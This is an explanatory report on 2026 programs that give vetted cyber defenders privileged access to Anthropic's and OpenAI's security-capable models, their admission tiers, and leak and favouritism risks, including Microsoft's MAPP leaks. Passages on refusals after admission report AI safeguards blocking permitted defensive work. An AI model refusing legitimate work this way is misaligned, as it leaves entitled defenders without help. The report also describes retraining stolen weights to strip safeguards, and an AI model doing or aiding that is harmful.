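# Leakage, misuse and favouritism risks of privileged defender access

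## What is privileged defender access, and why is it granted?

Privileged defender access means giving selected defenders earlier, fuller or less restricted use of a capability, or of secret security information, than everyone else gets. For many years, software makers have told chosen partners about flaws that have not yet been repaired. In 2026 AI developers began giving similar access to whole models, because their newest models had become very good at finding security flaws, a skill as useful for breaking into a system as for repairing it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer preparing a fix or an intruder preparing an attack.

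A developer with such a model can release it to everyone, but then attackers start work on the same day as the people who have to repair the flaws. It can keep the model to itself, but then the flaws remain, and a competitor or a foreign government eventually trains an equivalent. Or it can let some defenders use the model first, which gives them a head start that lasts until attackers have something equivalent. The case for the practice depends on the head start being long enough and on defenders using it.

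Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that maintain widely used software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. By November the company was selling one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

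OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot that eased restrictions on security work for users who could establish their identity and good faith. In May it announced Daybreak, a wider initiative that builds on the pilot, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*. Since August, Daybreak has had two access tiers, each with its own entry conditions and limits on use. Blue gives access to general-purpose models with fewer guardrails, and Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

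The Red models are cyber-permissive, meaning that they refuse fewer security requests than the public version. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of this difference, using requests for help with tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, complied with 95.0% of the requests, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5%, or 2.0% for Blue users. The test measures how often the models comply, not how skilled they are, but a developer would not want to give strangers a model that complies so readily. Both companies therefore reserve their most permissive models for vetted users, who are people or organisations that have passed checks on identity, purpose or security.

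### From flaw to installed patch

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its makers never intended. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a method that uses it to break into or disrupt a system. Researchers often write only a proof of concept, which is sample code that shows the flaw is real. A flaw is a zero-day while attackers can use it and the software's maker has not yet released a fix. The fix is called a patch, and it doesn't protect people who run the software until they install it.

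Researchers who want a flaw repaired usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish after an agreed period. When several parties know of the flaw, they may also agree to an embargo, a promise of silence until a set date. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report Anthropic published in May, describes the industry convention that Anthropic follows, which is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The delay gives users time to update.

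One early find went through this chain about as well as possible. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, contained a bug that let a stranger crash any server running it by sending a few pieces of data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) matched the bug to a short new check in code that was otherwise 27 years old. OpenBSD published the fix on 25 March, thirteen days before Anthropic announced Glasswing.

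Most discovered flaws have not progressed like that. On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard showed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and anyone may reuse. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gave the May figures as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Anthropic's first explanation was that the 90 days had barely begun, but that no longer holds. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, only about four in ten of those flaws would have had a known patch by November. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some reports are false alarms and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing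 it. Still, Anthropic said in May that the slow part was no longer finding flaws but checking, reporting and patching them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

A head start therefore helps most where one organisation finds the flaw, writes the patch and ships it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a public Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start helps much less where the finder has to wait for an unpaid maintainer to release a fix, and then for a hospital or water utility to install it.

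Nobody knows how long the head start lasts. Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook, guessed in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. The policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast in June that many rival companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If Stamos was right, the head start ended in October, with roughly one in eight of the open-source flaws reported by Anthropic patched. That figure comes from a dashboard that leaves out what the Glasswing partners fixed in their own products, so it shows the program where it is weakest.

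### The case for letting some defenders go first

The theory behind these programs predates them. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) starts from the fact that an AI model is both information and a tool. The information is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but a developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

Shevlane argued that sharing information is a poor way to control dual-use technology, because withholding too much prevents any use, while anyone with enough information to operate the technology can use it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so users either could not run it or found substitute code online and could use it without restriction. The giver also cannot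 take information back, and the recipient can pass it on.

Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and users reach it through an interface. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Separate controls prevent users from modifying or reproducing it, since someone with a copy could retrain the safeguards away. The developer can also monitor requests, block an account, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic has since extended the idea with products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finding, a suggested patch or an alert. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for this design on the grounds that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly.

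All this explains how a developer can hold on to control. It leaves open who should get more than the public gets, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, took up that question in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* proposes "differential access", which means shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The right approach depends on how dangerous the capability is:

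- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk capabilities: open them up and actively encourage defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk ones: control distribution and give certain defenders priority.
- **Deny by Default**, for the highest-risk ones: restrict them to a select few defenders.

Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, and this is the most important part of the proposal. If everyone were refused, attackers could still use open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced one or, if they are states, build their own. Defenders would then first encounter the capability in an attack. The paper calls this danger "offensive overhang" and suggests a small coalition of AI developers and "keystone defenders", whose software everyone else's depends on. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the examples given (Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation) all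 became Glasswing partners.

Together, these points make a strong argument for privileged access. Equivalent models are coming whatever any single developer does, and they won't be able to exploit flaws that defenders have already repaired. A cloud service lets defenders use the model without the developer handing it over, and a patch to a widely used program protects millions of people who have never heard of the model that found the flaw. Stamos called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary", and Willison, who had no access, thought extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

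How long a head start protects defenders depends on whether they can exhaust the supply of flaws. Stamos offered two possibilities. The number of flaws may be huge but finite, so that defenders can eventually fix them all, or new kinds of flaw may appear with every new model, in which case each head start protects only until the next release. Ee and Kraprayoon add that the extra time helps only if someone uses it. They compare restricted access to quarantine, which holds off a disease while someone makes and distributes a vaccine.

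### Access leaks, findings leaks and theft of the model

Privileged access can fail in several ways that the word "leak" lumps together, and they differ in what the developer can still do afterwards.

In an access leak, an outsider uses the restricted model, for example with a vetted user's stolen password. The developer can stop the leak by cutting off access, but it cannot recover what the outsider has already taken, and closing the account does not disable an exploit the outsider has already written. An access leak that goes unnoticed for long enough also becomes a findings leak.

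In a findings leak, details of unpatched flaws reach outsiders. Nobody can undo the leak, but the harm eventually ends because the details lose their value as users install patches. The severity depends on how many unpatched flaws were in the collection. Anthropic's collection is large. As of 2 November, it had reported about 4,460 flaws for which it knew of no patch, and its reviewers had confirmed many others that it did not yet have the capacity to report. In April, the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, remarked that a private company now held zero-day exploits for almost every software project people had heard of.

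Theft of the model itself is the worst case. A thief with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and enough computers can run it without the developer being able to monitor requests or cut off access. The thief can also retrain it to drop its safeguards. Patching any one flaw helps little, because the thief can look for another. The harm lasts until defenders have repaired most of the flaws such a model can find, or until equivalent models are widely available. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers, is a slower route to a similar result. Shevlane suggested quotas on requests as a check. Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation profoundly difficult to stop.

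### Four charges

Critics accuse privileged access of leakage, misuse, favouritism and self-interest.

Leakage is a worry partly because every added recipient is another place from which secrets can escape. Theft is another worry. Platformer objected that Glasswing concentrates risk, because a model this valuable makes Anthropic's weights much more worth stealing.

Vetted users might themselves misuse the model by attacking someone else's systems or selling what it produces. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks beyond those of ordinary use, including the risk that the model itself misbehaves.

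Favouritism is the charge that large firms and well-connected governments protect themselves first while everyone else waits, and that firms already strong in their markets become stronger. Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but accept that it divides "AI haves and have-nots". Shevlane gave two responses to the broader complaint that structured access centralises power. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for who gets what. The second is that releasing a technology to everyone does not spread power evenly either; for example, handcuffs are widely available, but the police still make the arrests. The second response is persuasive, but the first describes a possible arrangement, and in 2026 the companies still decide who gets access.

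The suspicion of self-interest is that a program exists to sell models or win political favour. Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though he thought the caution was justified this time. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was more critical. He found something "fishy" in figures that showed so many flaws and so few patches, and he objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Withholding details of unpatched flaws protects users, since publishing them would amount to a findings leak, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the program works.

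### Older arrangements as evidence

The AI programs are less than a year old, so much of the evidence on these risks comes from older arrangements. Software makers give security firms advance notice of flaws. Chip and operating-system makers coordinate repairs under embargo. Threat-sharing groups, many of them called ISACs (information sharing and analysis centres), circulate warnings among their members, and spyware companies sell intrusion tools to governments. In each case, the holder of something attackers want chooses who else may have it and relies on checks, contracts and the recipients' own interests to stop it spreading further. An employee with debts, or a partner that puts its own customers first, poses the same problem whether the secret is a memo or a login. The old and new arrangements have also begun to merge. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a pilot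 with the ISAC that serves American state and local governments.

The comparison with older cases is weakest for access to the model itself. Once a firm has emailed the details of a flaw, or delivered a hacking tool to a customer's own machines, it has little control over what happens next. A developer that runs its model as a service, by contrast, can monitor requests and close an account within minutes. The older cases therefore probably make access leaks look more lasting than they need to be. They are a close guide to findings leaks, because a flaw that Mythos discovers is the same kind of secret as one that a person discovers.

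The developer's advantage also depends on someone monitoring use. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, a setting under which the AI provider keeps no record of their requests or the answers. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its public Fable models for 30 days to look for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, however, eligible customers can use that model with zero retention while the company finishes a system that will run the monitoring on records in the customer's own storage. Until that system is ready, Anthropic will have no stored conversations to review if one of these customers misuses the model.

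## Who is admitted to AI defender programs, and who is left out?

In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had different ideas about which defenders should get access first. Anthropic picked organisations whose software a great many people depend on, while OpenAI offered to check people's identities and ease restrictions for those who passed. Each has since adopted parts of the other's approach. By December an independent researcher could apply for Anthropic's strongest security model but not for OpenAI's, roughly the reverse of the situation in April.

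### Anthropic: from chosen partners to applicants

Project Glasswing started on 7 April with roughly 50 partners. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It chose them based on the damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model.

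Anthropic knew that 200 organisations was a small start. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It was holding back a general release because neither it nor any other developer that it knew of had strong and precise enough safeguards. Access expanded over the summer, mostly indirectly. From August, customers on the Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but they could not use the model directly.

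Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which opened in mid-April. It relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. Under the July rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, applicants with a legitimate defensive reason could use the models for work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a flaw, but writing ransomware remained prohibited.

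On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three access tiers. All three include Mythos, so they now differ in what members may do with it. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Specialized Access is for small teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of that top tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and existing Glasswing members move into it.

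Mythos 5.2 joined the program in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to "vetted organizations", but individuals with any paid account can also apply for Defense Access and use the model if admitted, according to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page governing applications.

### OpenAI: from identity checks to restricted tiers

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February. Individuals could get access by passing an automated identity check, while researchers who wanted more permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only program. On 14 April the company said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, for the highest tiers.

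OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) appeared a week after Glasswing launched, and part of it reads like a reply. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and more automation over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

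GPT-5.4-Cyber, one of the most permissive models, went first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 early participants in the wider program. Eight were banks or other financial firms, and nine sold technology or security. None was a hospital, utility or open-source project. In May, OpenAI offered defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

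When OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August, it described both as available to approved individuals and organisations. It now accepts individual applications only for Blue, though a few individuals may still have Red access as an exception. Organisations already in Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which came out in early November.

Blue also offers individuals relaxed safeguards only on OpenAI's older models, although the company promised not to decide centrally who may defend themselves. Members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol apply the same safeguards to them as to the general public. OpenAI had some reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company delayed the first Astra model in August after testing revealed critical hacking abilities.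 OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

These were the rules at both companies in early December:

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks | Who decides | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Photo ID or business registration; login security; nature of the work | Mythos 5.2 and other models for defensive work | Anthropic, usually within two days | Reapply after seven days |
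| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Also background checks, controlled devices and proof of testing work | Penetration testing and exploit writing, for up to 75 people | Anthropic; target of two weeks, currently longer | Reapply after seven days; may receive Defense Access |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Also managed devices, and why Red Team Access is not enough | The highest-risk testing, for up to 25 people | Anthropic with the US government; no target | Reapply after seven days; may receive a lower tier |
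| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use; for individuals, also a paid plan and a hardware key | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI | Retry if offered; support staff cannot explain or overrule |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | GPT-5.6-Cyber; fewer refusals on the newest general models | OpenAI | As for Blue |
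| GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations already in Red | Separate approval and security setup | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | As for Blue |

Refused applicants get little guidance from either company. In July Anthropic had an appeal form and admitted it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". By December it advised them to apply again, preferably with stronger evidence.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed general grounds for refusal: work outside the program's defensive scope, failure to confirm who the applicant is, and the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels the applicant to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI warns applicants that its support staff cannot reveal details of the checks behind a failed verification. This keeps fraudsters from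 learning which check to prepare for next time, but it also means that honest applicants may not know what to correct.

### Selecting by importance or by identity

Each admission adds a lot of protection when developers choose members by the importance of their software. Some Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to a survey reported by Claims Journal. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found 5,500 between April and October. The partners had more staff and probably far more code to search, so the comparison doesn't measure how well Anthropic chose them, but it does suggest that most of the early benefit went to software whose owners were in the program. A short membership list also gives the developer fewer accounts to watch.

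The weakness is that somebody has to judge importance, which is easier to see in large organisations. A bank can count its customers, but the developer of a small library may not know how many products contain it.

Identity checks scale much better because OpenAI can verify thousands of people without ranking their projects, and unknown defenders can get in. But the checks don't show what someone intends or how well they protect their account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards.

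Neither company now uses a single test. Anthropic asks individuals for ID. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which amounts to judging how important the applicant is. This is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria that OpenAI promised in April.

### Four applicants

A large bank can get into almost any defender program. JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner and also on OpenAI's April list. To get Defense Access, a bank has to prove that it is a registered business, describe its security work and confirm that it has certain login protections, which it almost certainly already has. To get Red Team Access, its in-house testers have to show that the bank runs a security program, and the cybersecurity section of its annual report is enough evidence. They also need advance authorisation for each test and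 some evidence of competence, such as professional certificates.

Specialized Access is the first real obstacle for the bank. Anthropic requires it to show that it is authorised to test something like an interbank transfer system, and that the work includes activities Red Team Access doesn't allow. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough on its own. At OpenAI, the bank can apply for Red as an enterprise, but buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

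A volunteer who maintains a widely used library would have struggled to join Glasswing because Anthropic was admitting organisations, though the library may well have been important enough. Defense Access is now explicitly open to open-source maintainers. With a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, the volunteer can use Mythos to sort incoming reports and confirm which flaws are real. OpenAI's Blue tier requires similar proof of identity plus a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. The volunteer can't join Red Team Access or Red, because both are for organisations. Someone who maintains a project under a pseudonym also has to decide whether to reveal their identity to an AI company.

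An independent researcher without an employer passes and fails at the same points as a maintainer, but the failure matters more. Maintainers mostly need to repair flaws, while researchers often need a working demonstration to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious. Both companies put exploit development in tiers that individuals can't apply for. Defense Access covers independent bug-bounty work, in which researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws, but only as far as confirming them. Blue offers even less for this purpose, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost all the advanced requests in OpenAI's test even with Blue access.

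A testing firm can support its application for Anthropic's Red Team Access with one recent credit, in the firm's own name, for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A researcher who sets up a company and has their next discovery credited to it could therefore meet an evidence requirement that isn't open to individuals. The company would still need suitable accounts, controlled devices and background checks, and Anthropic warns that the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval. Without that credit or an equivalent, a small firm needs at least two certified testers, which rules out anyone working alone.

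Anthropic's tiers cover a member's own systems by default, but the small hospital's contractor works on systems that belong to the hospital. The contractor therefore has to join first and then get separate approval for a "managed service", in which its staff run the model, review its output and give the hospital only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications from contractors that want to give hospital staff a tool they can prompt themselves.

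OpenAI's rules are less clear about contractors. Members may test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it, but they may not use Daybreak for customers, and OpenAI refers firms with customer-facing work to a separate partner program. A contractor testing a client's network seems to fall under both rules and would have to ask OpenAI which one applies. The hospital could apply in its own name, but one that relies on a contractor may have nobody on staff to use the access.

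### Refusals after admission

Most documented complaints come from people whose requests the models blocked, whether or not they had been admitted to a program. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Researchers using GPT-5.5-Cyber reported the same problem to OpenAI. That model was supposed to be the permissive option, but it completed only 57.3% of requests in one test, far fewer than its successor. Anthropic also warns members that its safeguards will sometimes block work that their tier allows.

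Other people were turned away because of how they accessed the model. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user doing defensive work asked how to apply to the program and was told that Cursor offered it to Enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. Anthropic's own rules let individuals apply directly, so the restriction came from Cursor.

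OpenAI itself caused a more serious disruption when, after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from some individual Blue members. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of readmission. A member could lose the tool halfway through investigating a break-in without having done anything wrong.

The process can also work well. A researcher writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude blocked a piece of security work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. A few such accounts can't establish how often either company turns away legitimate defenders, and Anthropic says only "occasionally", without giving a figure.

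### What maintainers and small public bodies get instead

Both companies have tried to help open-source maintainers without giving them the most permissive models. By April OpenAI had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. In May it also offered selected maintainers of critical projects conditional access to Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws. But the first named recipients of its $10 million in security grants were the specialist firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits.

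Anthropic gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations through Glasswing. In August it added a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, for organisations that help maintainers patch their projects or automate the work. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which uses Anthropic's strongest models to regularly scan projects that sign up, for free. Maintainers who would never qualify for Red Team Access can now get much of what they would have found with it.

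Small public bodies have a similar offer. Hoodline (2026) reported that Anthropic would give American state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments and weekly technical training.

Some critics think the arrangement still favours companies. In November the software developer Andrew O'Shei argued that restricting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted enterprises leaves independent maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools", though he welcomed the head start in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026). The complaint is right about GPT-6 Cyber, but maintainers can get defender access by other routes.

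Their larger problem is the backlog of unrepaired flaws, and a free scanner can easily add to it. Anthropic intends to propose patches as well as find flaws, which should help, but someone who knows the project still has to check each patch. Credits pay for use of the model but not for the maintainer's time. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged when announcing its wider Cyber Mission in October that Glasswing had found many flaws without yet achieving "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Paid reviewers would probably help this group more than admission to a higher tier.

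### Which exclusions have a security reason?

Some rules clearly protect the model. A physical security key makes a stolen password much less useful, and a maintainer working alone can buy one. Limits of 75 or 25 users reduce how many people can leak access. Anthropic also has a reason to bar outside customers from prompting a member's tools, since it would have no way of vetting those customers.

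Cost explains other exclusions. Neither program admits individuals on free accounts. At Anthropic, people on the cheapest paid plan, Pro, must also buy credits to use Mythos. The standard price of Mythos 5.2 is $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $40 per million produced. These sums are trivial for a bank but could matter to a volunteer scanning a large project. Payment details may help a little in tracing a user, but a criminal can afford a subscription as easily as a volunteer can.

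Several more exclusions are a matter of convenience. Anthropic can't admit most customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of suspicious requests. The review is required for security, but defenders who use Bedrock are left out because of an engineering delay. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI attributes partly to its identity-verification requirements.

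Even a rule with a good security reason can be relaxed for business customers. In April, organisations with zero data retention could not join Anthropic's program, according to its early application form, *Cyber Use Case*. By December, organisations that already had an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models could join and keep the exemption for internal work, while everyone else had to let Anthropic store their data.

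The rule that admits only organisations to the most permissive tiers is the hardest to classify. An employer can run background checks, control its staff's computers and dismiss someone who breaks the rules, but nobody does this for a person working alone. Yet if a one-person company with a single credited discovery can apply to Anthropic and its owner can't apply as an individual, the rule partly selects applicants by whether they have registered a company. Anthropic could instead ask experienced individuals for an independent background check, a dedicated computer and a record of responsible disclosure. Checking these would take reviewers' time, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews already take longer than their two-week target.

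## How do secrets leak from vetted organisations?

Microsoft has shared security secrets with vetted outsiders for far longer than any AI developer has. Since 2008, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it has told selected security vendors about flaws in its products shortly before releasing the patches. This gives the vendors time to update their antivirus software and other products to recognise attacks that exploit them. Their customers then have some protection while they test the patch and decide when to install it.

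Members of Microsoft's MAPP sign a non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft has often sent them a proof of concept along with the description of a flaw, and an attacker would want both. The programme has had one confirmed leak, in 2012, and at least two suspected leaks since.

### The 2012 leak

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people operate a Windows computer remotely. Two days later it learned that somebody had published a proof of concept. Yunsun Wee, a director at Microsoft, wrote that the details appeared to match what the company had given MAPP members before the patch.

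Luigi Auriemma, who found the flaw, had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which passes researchers' discoveries on to software makers. The code published on a Chinese website contained a packet (a small block of network data) that Auriemma had edited by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft partnership gives the boot to Chinese security firm*. Someone else could have found the same flaw independently, but would hardly have written the same packet, so the code came from someone at ZDI, Microsoft or a MAPP member who had handled his report. Auriemma blamed Microsoft and thought the leak had probably happened during distribution to members, but admitted to "some doubts".

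Microsoft investigated and found that a member, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft expelled the firm but declined to give details, so outsiders don't know whether DPTech published the code, passed it to someone who did, or lost control of it.

The visible damage was small. The code could crash a computer, but Microsoft knew of no public code that could take one over, and anyone who had installed the patch was safe. But the two days are only the time the leak took to become public. Whoever had the code may have had it before the patch came out, when no one could protect themselves by installing it.

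### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

The second case did far more damage, but the evidence that MAPP caused it is weaker. SharePoint Server is software that organisations run on their own machines to store and share documents. In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at Viettel Cyber Security, combined two flaws to break into it at Pwn2Own, a public hacking contest. Microsoft scheduled the patches for 8 July.

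Microsoft told MAPP members about the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness, in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025). Those dates are fourteen days, five days and one day before the release, which fits what is known of the program's notice periods. The Morning Telegraph reported that most members get 24 hours' notice and a smaller group gets five days. In Raywood's *Microsoft SharePoint Compromise Pinned on Potential Leak*, Childs described a first round two weeks before release.

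Attackers were trying to use the flaws by 7 July, the day before the patches came out. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) gives that date and names two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and Storm-2603, which Microsoft believes with moderate confidence is based in China. The security firm Check Point first saw attempts on the same day, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*.

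The July patches turned out to be incomplete. By 18 July attackers were breaking into servers on a large scale, and Storm-2603 had begun deploying ransomware. Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported that it did not yet cover every supported version. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported more than 400 victim organisations, including the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile.

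Installing the final patch didn't necessarily keep attackers out either, because they had stolen cryptographic keys from the servers and could use them to get back in later. Owners also had to replace the keys. After a findings leak, a patch ends the harm only for people who weren't attacked before installing it.

### Did MAPP leak in 2025?

Childs thought the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had built the exploits from Microsoft's notices. The timing does look bad for the program, but MAPP members had notice for two of the roughly seven and a half weeks between the contest and the patch. Attackers who found the flaws on their own and started on a random day in that period would have had about a one in four chance of starting after the first notice. The earliest known attack was on 7 July, the same day as the last notice. That match is more striking, although earlier attacks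 may have gone unnoticed.

The contest itself is one alternative explanation. Every capable hacking group could learn from it that SharePoint had a serious weakness, but not what the weakness was, since Khoa's screenshot and other technical details appeared only after the first attacks. Because of the contest, several parties also knew the details before any member received them through MAPP, including Microsoft, ZDI (which runs the contest) and Khoa's employer. Somebody could therefore have leaked them without MAPP being involved. Childs's employer, Trend Micro, owns ZDI and belongs to MAPP, so it had the information by both routes.

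The incomplete patch explains much of what happened later. Childs was struck that attackers had an exploit that got around the patch a day before Microsoft released it, according to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*. However, according to Microsoft's analysis, the attackers of 7 July used the two original flaws, which needed no bypass. Once the patch was out, anyone could study what it changed and look for what it missed. On 10 July, Khoa wrote publicly that the exploit needed only a single request. The mass attacks of mid-July can therefore be explained without a leak, but the attempts on 7 July remain unexplained.

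The attackers could have discovered the exploit independently. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable noted that another researcher, Soroush Dalili, had reproduced it with help from Google's Gemini, and that the attackers might have worked in a similar way. But the patch and Khoa's post were public by the time Narang said this, so the example is weak evidence of what someone could have managed on 7 July. Microsoft's account also suggests that all three groups were active early. Three separate discoveries in the same few weeks would be quite a coincidence, so the groups more likely had a common source, perhaps a leak or one group that shared its work.

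A leak probably best explains the first attacks, and MAPP is the most obvious source. But the argument rests on timing and opportunity, and nobody has produced direct evidence like Auriemma's packet.

Microsoft has not publicly said that a MAPP member leaked the SharePoint flaws, though many accounts imply more than it has confirmed. When Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported the leak inquiry, the company said it would review the episode as part of its standard process. In August it confirmed that it had limited what MAPP members receive in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members now get a general written description instead of a proof of concept, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint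 attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

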